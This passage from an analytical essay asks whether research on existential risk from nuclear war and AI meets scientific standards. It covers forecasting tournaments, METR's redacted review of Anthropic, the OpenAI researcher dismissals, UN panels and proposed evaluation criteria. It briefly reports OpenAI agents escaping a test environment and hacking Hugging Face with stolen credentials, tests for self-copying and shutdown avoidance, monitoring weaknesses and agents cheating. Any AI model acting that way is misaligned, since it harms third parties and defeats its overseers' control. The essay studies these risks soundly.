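| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, last estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
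| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in the first two rows may not be the result of persuasion, since many participants did not credit them to the arguments they had heard. The two groups seem to have understood each other, as each could summarise the other's case well. They agreed that very capable AI was coming this century, but disagreed about how soon it would take charge, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

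One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

An example with invented figures shows why resolving a crux may narrow a disagreement so little. A worried person puts the risk at 20% and sees a 40% chance that testers will find these abilities. That person would move to 26% if the testers found them and 16% if they didn't. The average is 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% = 20%, so the worried person expects no change on average, as any consistent forecaster must. A sceptic who gives the finding only a 10% chance expects the worried person to end up at 0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 16% = 17%. The sceptic expects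 the gap to narrow only because the two disagree about what the testers will find. In the real study, most of the disagreement concerned later events, so answers due by 2030 could not settle much of it.

Cruxes also need exact definitions. A LessWrong reader of Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out that one criterion for dangerous abilities looked much harder to meet than the others: breaking into secured computing clusters and running across them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Two people who had accepted the crux in 2023 could easily disagree about whether this incident counts.

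Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from well-informed peers is sensible, but a whole group can keep the same view if every member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

Opponents in other fields rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Several had learned where each side's theory held. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants got less out of the method, partly because they could not run an experiment at the end.

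They did get a clearer account of the disagreement, though there may be easier ways to get one. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used software to extract the main arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found, as the institute had, that the two sides differ mainly over causes and forecasts rather than moral values.

Another approach is to decide what a test result would mean before anyone knows it. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight specialists and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If AI does reach that level, there will be a record of what each forecaster expected to follow.

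Adversarial collaboration would suit the study of nuclear winter better than it suits the study of AI takeover. The Los Alamos team and its critics could agree how much soot would count against each side, then burn samples of material from a city. They would have the result within months.

### Classified work and company secrets

Reviewers can check only the evidence they can see, and governments keep much of the evidence about nuclear war secret by law. The National Academies published the first phase of their study of nuclear risk methods in 2023. The second phase used classified material, so the public can read only an abridged version. A reader without a security clearance cannot tell whether the missing parts support the conclusions, weaken them or merely illustrate them.

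People with clearances can review each other's classified work thoroughly, but they work for a small number of institutions, most of which depend on the government whose weapons they study. Some secrets come out eventually. The public learned of Vasily Arkhipov's part in the Cuban missile crisis about 40 years later, which helped historians but was too late for anyone estimating the risk during the Cold War.

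AI secrets usually belong to companies, which say that publishing their work could let competitors copy it and help others build dangerous systems sooner. The second reason resembles the case for classifying bomb designs, but classification has settled rules about who may read a document, whereas a company can largely write its own. Governments and companies share a conflict of interest, because both can use secrecy to hide embarrassing information.

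### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a reviewer can learn a lot that may never reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact anything it wanted. METR could disclose only how much access it had, that the company had made cuts, and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

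METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Readers can examine some of what is left. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that the rate had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff polled on Slack estimated speed-ups of up to 12 times in their own work, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

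Outsiders are least able to check the claim that matters most for the future. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, and METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted at length in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell whether a given cut was made for safety or for business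 reasons.

Some redactions weaken a review much less than losing most of the best evidence does. METR judged the cuts to an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI to be justified on balance (METR, 2025). For a later sabotage report, METR received five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026).

A company could also let more people see the full report without publishing it, as governments do with classified work. Reviewers might come from a state body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report. Sharing secrets also risks exposing them. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

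Anthropic has since offered better terms for other work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees about the same access to its internal systems as its own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. If Anthropic interprets those exceptions narrowly, outsiders should be able to check much more of what this team publishes.

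METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it depends on them for access. So far this has not stopped it from publishing criticism of Anthropic.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

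The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Korbak had also warned repeatedly that people might lose the ability to monitor how AI agents reason.

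Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published its investigation. Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule, and the rule may have been too strict for people whose work involved outside evaluators.

Whoever is right, employees who don't know what caused the dismissals will probably tell evaluators less. The three researchers feared this kind of effect. OpenAI could reduce it by publishing clear rules on what staff may share. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with external assessors, and outside scrutiny has continued. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

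### Official panels

Governments have set up panels to work out what the published research shows as a whole. Three of these panels deal directly with nuclear war or AI.

| Panel | Members | How they are chosen | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war | 21 | The Secretary-General appoints them after a public call and nominations from states | One, due in 2027 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | The General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Annual, with the first due by July 2026 |
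| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | A chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | January 2025 and February 2026 |

The nuclear panel grew out of a 2023 proposal by scientific advisers to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The last comparable UN study dates from 1988. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists seven fields that the members must cover, from radiation and climate to agriculture and the social sciences. The mandate ranges from local effects in the first days to worldwide effects decades later. It includes radioactive fallout, which Congress had left out of the National Academies' 2025 review. The panel first met in September 2025 and consulted governments and campaigners in April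 2026.

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States objected that the panel's mandate went too far and asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel's task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, so catastrophic risk is only part of its subject.

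The International AI Safety Report focuses on risks from general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers, but the writers had the final say over the content. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line. This makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets governments bargain over the wording.

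All three panels can bring together specialists who seldom read each other's work. This is especially useful for nuclear winter, because the result depends on weapons, fires, climate and food. A panel can also record disagreement that a reader of only one team's paper would not see. The first International AI Safety Report noted that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the risk modest but serious enough to need attention.

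Independence is harder to judge. Members of both UN panels serve as individuals, not as government representatives, but they still have views and employers. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is a deputy chair of the nuclear panel. Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reports that at the panel's first meeting he hoped it would show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The panel had not yet examined that conclusion, and more than a billion people survive even the worst case in Xia and colleagues' famine study. Another member, Manvendra Dubey, works at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, according to New India Abroad. People with different backgrounds may catch each other's errors, provided the final report shows where they disagreed.

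None of these panels was set up to produce new evidence. A General Assembly resolution can't make a nuclear state reveal its target lists or make a company release what it removed from METR's report. If two panels reach the same conclusion from the same papers, their agreement isn't independent support for it. The nuclear panel can identify gaps, though, because its mandate includes naming areas for future research.

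Panels on AI also struggle to keep up with new results. The first International AI Safety Report was finished in early December 2024. Before it came out the next month, OpenAI announced much stronger results from its o3 model, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about them. The team later published two short updates between the full reports.

Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a commission of 37 experts set up by The Lancet, a medical journal, compared 17 threats to health up to 2100 and ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI highest. The commission used disability-adjusted life years, which count years lost to early death or lived in poor health, to put threats such as famine, smoking and engineered pandemics on one scale. But a count that stops in 2100 leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and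 the loss of those lives is much of what separates extinction from other disasters.

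## Criteria for counting the work as science

Before a panel can summarise the research, its members have to decide which studies deserve any weight. They can't wait to see which conclusions come true, so they have to judge each study by how its researchers reached their conclusion. Calling a study legitimate means that people should treat it as science or sound scholarship, even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong. A careless guess that happens to be right doesn't meet that standard, while a careful study such as the 1983 nuclear winter paper can meet it despite being wrong about how cold it would get.

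### What researchers have proposed

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel made an early attempt at a standard in 2013. They compared seven ways of estimating the probability of human extinction, from asking people for a number to running computer models of many possible worlds. They judged each method by criteria that included the effort it takes, the transparency of its inputs and outputs, its acceptability to academics and policymakers, and its accuracy in other contexts. They recommended combining the methods.

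Beard, Rowe and Fox judged methods by four criteria in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. The first is rigour, meaning how well a method uses the little evidence there is. The second is how well it handles uncertainty, including its users' biases. The third is accessibility, meaning whether a small research group could apply it, and the fourth is utility, meaning whether its results help with policy and persuade people. They were wary of Tonn and Stiefel's idea of giving the results of every method to one panel, because different ways of looking at a risk might blur into one.

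The National Academies concluded in 2023 that results on nuclear risk are most valuable when the method and assumptions are clear, others can repeat the process, people trust the analysis, and it addresses a decision someone faces.

Only some of these criteria bear on whether work is scientific. Rigour and transparency clearly do, but being cheap or easy to use doesn't make a method more scientific. Acceptance and trust are poor guides when the audience can't check the work, because they may depend on a famous person's reputation. Beard, Rowe and Fox remark that people often accept a well-known person's judgement more readily than a group judgement that includes it. Accuracy in other contexts would be the best evidence, but it is hard to extend to extinction, since even superforecasters did much worse on questions more than 12 months ahead.

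### Eight principles for AI safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI. It sets out eight principles and a guide for scoring papers against them.

| Principle | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and tests, or explain what they are withholding |
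| Full reporting | Publish failures as well as successes, and declare funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the evidence supports |
| Independent verification | Get an outside team to try to break any major safety claim |
| Stewardship | Keep data and models in permanent versions that others can find and cite |
| Organised scepticism | Make hostile review normal, publish the criticism and reward people who find flaws |
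| Uncertainty accounting | Keep an up-to-date list of assumptions, unknowns and ways the claim could fail |
| Clear limits | Label speculation, and say which decisions the claim can support |

The last row combines two requirements because Navaie calls the eighth principle "epistemic hygiene" in one table and "decision relevance" in another. A scorer who followed the guide would check only for decision relevance.

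Navaie intends these rules to let an outsider reconstruct a claim and challenge it, but does not expect them to prove that any AI system is safe. People can give a general-purpose system an unlimited variety of inputs, so no finite set of tests can rule out every failure. Navaie compares this to medicine, where trials can't cover every patient but still make claims about a drug easier to check.

The requirements depend on how people will use the claim. Someone exploring a new idea only has to label conjectures, list the main unknowns and declare conflicts of interest. A company that uses a result to justify releasing a system has to meet all eight principles. The company may keep dangerous details secret, but a committee with an outside member must publicly record what kind of material was withheld, who decided to withhold it and when they will reconsider. Such a record would have made Anthropic's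 cuts to METR's report easier to judge.

Navaie also proposes choosing some important claims by lottery for independent checking. If each claim had a 10% chance of selection, a company that made 20 such claims would have an 88% chance of at least one being checked.

The evidence that researchers fall short of these standards is limited. In a pilot study of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share citing one could be as high as 28%, but that would still be low for work on preventing catastrophes.

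In a second exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight scored zero for full reporting and for a structured record of uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published scores for it average about 0.6. The newest of the eight papers dates from 2023, so the exercise provides little evidence about current practice. Navaie scored the ten pilot papers alone, and a second person scored only three of the eight. These results still need an outside check under the proposed standard, and Navaie describes them as preliminary.

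### A survey of 67 probability claims

Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They used their own criteria to rate the methods behind these claims, along with some methods that nobody had yet used for existential risk.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
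| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by the expert's record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
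| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal judgements, and the researchers were less sure of some than of others. Every method does badly on at least one criterion. The most rigorous methods are the hardest for a small group to use, which helps explain why weaker ones are so common. The quality of the work also depends on skill, so a careful survey can be better than a fault tree built carelessly.

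Of the survey's 66 sources (its headline count is 67 claims), 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument, including every source on AI. Using opinion is not unscientific in itself, and other sciences often turn to experts when data is scarce. Beard, Rowe and Fox object to how carelessly people did it. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few of those who gave estimates reported any training. Many gave an exact figure and hedged it with vague words, when a range would have been more informative.

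Averaging opinions can also cause errors that are easy to miss. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance that it then kills everyone.

| Expert | Chance of superintelligence | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Chance of extinction from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

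Multiplying the first two medians gives 25%, nearly three times the median in the last column. A paper that multiplies the survey medians for each step may reach a figure that none of the experts would accept.

The most serious complaint in the survey is that researchers keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist. One widely cited figure for the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Several sources took a probability of extinction from a 2006 working paper about why nobody has found intelligent life on other planets. The paper was never published, and Beard, Rowe and Fox could not find a copy online, so readers had no way to check the number.

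Researchers may leave out their reasoning and doubts to protect their reputations, since a clear argument makes mistakes easier to find. One recommendation is to follow the UN's climate panel, which describes probability and confidence separately. An analyst could then call both an asteroid strike and an AI catastrophe unlikely this decade, but with high confidence about the asteroid and low confidence about AI.

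### What has changed for AI since 2020

AI researchers have since done much of what the survey recommended. No superforecasters had tried to predict human extinction when the survey appeared. In the 2022 tournament they did so and gave written reasons, and Carlsmith set out his own judgement in steps. Researchers have also built Bayesian networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks, tested in a randomised trial whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, and measured how often AI agents cheat.

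Estimates of extinction risk have improved less. Those from the tournament and Carlsmith still depend on opinion. Readers can now see more easily how people reached their numbers, but the measurements mostly concern how existing systems behave.

### Whether the whole claim must be testable

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation could show that it is false. Estimates of existential risk seem to fail this test. Sagan, quoted by Beard, Rowe and Fox, wrote that such predictions can't be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". Suppose someone gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100. If everyone died, nobody would be left to assess the estimate. If people were still alive in 2101, that would be consistent with the estimate, which made survival 97% likely. An estimate of 0.1% would have made survival only 1.03 times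 as likely, so the survivors would have slightly more reason to believe it.

Estimates of extinction risk are hard to test, partly because a single outcome usually can't refute a probability. One dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists check such forecasts by collecting hundreds of them and seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Researchers can't do this for human extinction, but they can for many of the smaller events that might lead to it.

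The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed Popper's idea into a standard that is easier to apply to parts of an argument. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the error had the claim been false. A climate model's match to the cooling after a volcanic eruption is good evidence for the model if the modellers made their prediction without knowing the answer, but much weaker evidence if they adjusted the model until it matched. Navaie applies the standard to AI. If a system passes 999 tests out of 1,000, the one failure is more informative about its safety than the 999 successes, because a safety claim has to rule out such failures.

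Some questions about existential risk may be what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-science", questions of fact that people can put to science but that science can't answer. *Science and Trans-Science*, a published letter in reply, found the idea useful but objected that Weinberg had combined questions science can never answer with those it can't answer yet.

Some questions in this field can be answered by research and others, for practical purposes, cannot, so it is a mistake to dismiss the whole subject as untestable or to defend all of it as science. Nobody has measured how much flammable material a typical block in Karachi contains, but engineers could. Showing from experience alone that the annual chance of nuclear war is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war, so that question is practically unanswerable. It may also be impossible to determine how likely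 an AI system far more capable than any existing one would be to try to take over, at least until such a system exists. But researchers can already test whether a particular safeguard works on a particular system.

It therefore seems reasonable to demand tests of the parts and not of the whole. Hellman's chapter in the study edited by Scouras relies on the same idea. But testing every part is not enough if the parts affect each other or some are missing. In the 2024 follow-up to their study, the National Academies wrote that a reliable analysis needs a realistic and "in principle complete" description of how the present could lead to the outcome. No study of nuclear war or AI could meet that standard if it were taken literally. Researchers can still state which routes their study leaves out and which steps nobody has tested.

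Researchers should also say what evidence would change their minds. If someone treats an AI system's failure in a safety test as proof of danger, and its success as proof that it is hiding something, then no result could count against their view, and running more tests does not test it.

In an older argument about legitimacy, Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy* that critics of AI risk often attacked the plots of films, such as a robot uprising, instead of what researchers had written. To get a better debate, Eden and colleagues published a book in 2013 that followed each essay with a short rebuttal by a known critic. The rebuttals were a fair way to expose weak arguments, but they did not test claims as an experiment would.

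### Whether high stakes raise or lower the standard

Sagan (1983) wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less serious matters. The philosopher Huw Price seems to hold the opposite view in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously.

They are answering different questions, as the captain of a ship in icy water could explain. Suppose that slowing down costs one hour, and that hitting an iceberg would be as bad as losing 10,000 hours. The captain should slow down if

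chance of an iceberg > cost of slowing down / cost of a collision = 1 / 10,000

Price is concerned with when to take precautions, and Sagan with when to believe a prediction. A 1% chance that a faint shape is an iceberg is easily enough reason for a ship's captain to slow down, but the captain should not write in the log that there is an iceberg ahead, because there probably isn't.

Navaie argues that the worse a failure would be, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be.

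| Question | What higher stakes require |
|---|---|
| Should people look into this danger or take precautions? | Less evidence is enough |
| Should people believe that the catastrophe will happen? | Stronger evidence |
| Should people believe that they are safe? | Stronger evidence |

High stakes therefore make it harder to justify confidence in either direction. Sagan did not fully meet his own standard in 1983, when he publicised nuclear winter before the paper was published. Publicising a possible danger early is easy to defend on Price's principle, provided readers can tell that the danger is only possible.

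Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. Price thought the journal could not possibly have had enough expertise to dismiss the concern, especially when leading computer scientists shared it, and compared the case to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials attacked the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

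The comparison with the *Challenger* engineers supports listening to specialists, but those engineers had designed the part that failed and had data about it. Price accepts that AI specialists are less directly connected to the danger they predict, but replies that risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but a rough probability is still less informative than a good one.

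Deciding how low the bar should be is harder. Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide, with about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If the limit applied to each year of using AI, confirming from experience that the risk was below it would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. No realistic evidence could then justify setting the concern aside, which is a problem for a principle meant to help people decide which risks to ignore.

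A related objection is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger could demand money by threatening an enormous disaster, and make the threat larger whenever the victim doubted it. Under the captain's formula, a large enough claimed loss would justify action however small its probability. Price replies that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Considering expertise gives people a good reason to dismiss the stranger's threat, but the claimed probabilities for AI are the same estimates whose quality is in dispute.

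Whether a precaution is justified also depends on what society gives up for it. Price's principle easily justifies funding research into a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance, because the research costs little compared with the loss. Banning a useful technology means giving up much more, so the same principle justifies a ban only if the disaster is more likely. A critic can therefore consistently accept that AI risk deserves study and still reject a particular restriction.

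### Caution or bold search

Most of these criteria reward caution, but the philosopher of science Currie worries in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that science is already too cautious for this subject. Currie divides research into "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to what people already believe, and "hot" ones, which jump to distant possibilities. For example, someone who sees 1, 3, 5 and 7 will probably guess that 9 comes next. A hotter search would also consider less obvious rules that fit the same numbers.

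Several features of modern science favour cold searches. Scientists need their colleagues' approval to get published, hired and funded. Grant committees like projects with clear goals and likely results, and the head of a large laboratory who takes a gamble risks other people's careers too. Only three or four in every hundred PhD students in the United Kingdom get a permanent university post, so most young scientists can't risk a failed project. Even showing interest in a disreputable idea can damage a scientist's reputation.

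For many subjects this does no harm. But existential risks are mostly unprecedented and involve complex systems that affect each other, and researchers may not yet know where the most serious ones will come from. Currie therefore argues that the field needs hotter searches. He calls a science "well adapted" if its incentives encourage the kind of work its subject needs. Geologists and palaeontologists provide a partial model because they study unique events with little evidence, and often make progress by speculating and then looking for traces that would support or undermine their ideas.

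A community can search boldly even if each member is cautious, as long as they start from different places. In some simple mathematical models, a group explores more options when its members see less of each other's results, because they don't all settle on the same early favourite. These models usually contain only two options, so they are weak evidence about real laboratories, but they give some reason to think that sharing everything from the start, as Navaie demands, could narrow the search.

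In a reply to Currie, *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, Schneider (2020) uses remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli to question how widely Currie's account applies. Rovelli had complained that theoretical physicists spend too much time on speculative ideas with little support from established physics. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands very well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science. Currie admits the related weakness that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. By his measure, a researcher who picked far-fetched disasters at random would count as highly creative.

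The dispute is easier to settle if boldness and caution apply at different stages of research. A researcher looking for overlooked dangers should be free to speculate, since a bad idea wastes only a little time. Someone who publishes a probability for governments to use needs much stronger support. Navaie's sliding scale already works roughly this way, because exploratory work has to meet few requirements. But a number from an exploratory paper could later appear in a policy report without its warnings, much as weak estimates did in the survey of 67 claims.

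### One checklist, two studies

The proposals overlap enough to form a single checklist. The table applies such a checklist to Xia and colleagues' 2022 study of famine after a nuclear war, which fed a climate model's output into simulations of crops and fisheries, and to Carlsmith's 2021 report, which multiplied subjective probabilities for six claims about power-seeking AI.

| Criterion | Famine after nuclear war | Power-seeking AI |
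|---|---|---|
| The question has a clear outcome and time limit | Pass: people without food two years after a specified war | Mostly: the date is 2070, but "existential catastrophe" needs a value judgement |
| Readers can follow the reasoning | Pass, with some technical knowledge | Pass: six steps and their probabilities |
| Another team would get a similar answer | Partly: climate models agree on lost sunlight, but not on how long soot lasts | Fail: reviewers ranged from well under 1% to more than 70% |
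| The inputs come from measurements | Partly: good for sunlight and ordinary harvests, poor for city fires | Fail: every figure is a judgement |
| Researchers have tested the parts | Partly: volcanoes and wildfires test some links | Mostly fail: tests of current AI systems bear on only some of the steps |
| The study gives a fair account of uncertainty | Partly: six amounts of soot, but not how likely each is | Pass: he tried values that gave results from about 1% to about 40% |
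| Critics have examined it | Pass: rival teams have challenged the soot estimates it relies on | Pass: the funder published named reviewers' comments |
| It helps with a decision | Pass: it shows how much depends on trade and on grain fed to animals | Partly: it shows where people disagree, but not which policy would work |

Carlsmith defined his terms, showed his reasoning and warned readers not to rely on the final number. His report is a legitimate structured argument that a philosopher or policy analyst can reasonably build on. But his 5% estimate is not a measurement, so a newspaper would be wrong to report it as a scientific finding.

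The famine study is closer to ordinary science, because other teams can repeat most of its calculations and test some of them against real events. It adapts a large scientific model, which is the type of method that Beard, Rowe and Fox rated highest. Its weakest point is its assumptions about how cities burn, which come near the start of the chain of calculations. Readers can forget this weakness when they see a precise number of starving people at the end. The study's question is also easier than Carlsmith's, since it assumes the war happens and does not estimate the chance of extinction.

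The criteria are not equally important, so adding up the passes would be a mistake. Publishing reviewers' comments can't make up for having no measurements, though it lets readers see how much of the result is opinion. The table is more useful for deciding what research to do next. For the famine study, the obvious step is to measure the fuel in cities. For Carlsmith's argument, researchers could begin by testing his third step, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. They could give several teams the same model and budget, ask some to make it as useful as possible and the others to make it safe as well, and compare the results. That would not settle how hard it is to make a much more capable system safe, but it would give the next person who estimates that step a measurement to compare their estimate with.

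## Whether shared values and funding bias the research

A study can do well on every criterion in a checklist and still mislead if most of the people able to criticise it share its assumptions or depend on the same donors. The best-known complaint of this kind came from inside the field, in a December 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* said that existing approaches were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger.

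### The case against the dominant approach

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Not every researcher accepts all three, but a revised version of the paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that these beliefs shape how existential risk is defined.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation. It therefore puts a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years but invent very little in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Anyone who adopts the definition has taken a position on what humanity should achieve before looking at any evidence.

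Ord's definition sounds more neutral because it refers only to humanity's "potential". He suggests making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can say what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They also prefer Bostrom's openness about his values to an abstract definition that may hide the values behind it.

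They also argue that researchers speak for humanity without having consulted it. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Transhumanists are an even narrower group, and 90% of the 760 who answered a 2007 survey were men. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, add that "humanity" sounds like one body with one interest, although people differ greatly in how exposed they are to a danger and how much they did to create it. A powerful state could present its own interests as everybody's.

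Finally, Cremer and Kemp fear that the approach will lead to harmful policies. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that somebody may invent a technology so destructive that it ruins civilisation by default. Bostrom discussed a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials can send police or drones to stop a suspect. He wrote that in some scenarios governments would need such surveillance before the technology exists. A dictator could find that argument useful. Emergency powers may not save lives either, since one study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments used more of them, after allowing for the disaster's severity.

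The argument about definitions is hard to answer. The argument about harmful policies shows that people could misuse the research, not that they have. Part of that argument is also out of date. Cremer and Kemp complained that researchers rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology because they assumed somebody would build it anyway. But in 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development, and MIRI wants to stop work on superintelligence.

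### What Cremer and Kemp would change

Their first remedy is to separate the study of extinction from its ethics. Some researchers would study how catastrophes happen and how likely they are to kill everyone, while philosophers would ask how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are worth having. Someone modelling famine after a nuclear war could then estimate how many people would go hungry without deciding whether unborn people matter. The separation would also prevent news reports from describing Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, as they often do.

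They also want the field to borrow methods from disaster research. One example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Spraying looks fairly safe on a list of hazards, but if a nuclear war stopped it for a long time, the warming that the particles had been offsetting would return quickly, adding to the war's other damage.

The last two remedies are to bring in people with different backgrounds and beliefs, and to put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Cremer and Kemp expect this to make judgements more accurate as well as fairer. They cite work by Hong and Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperformed a more uniform group whose members were individually better.

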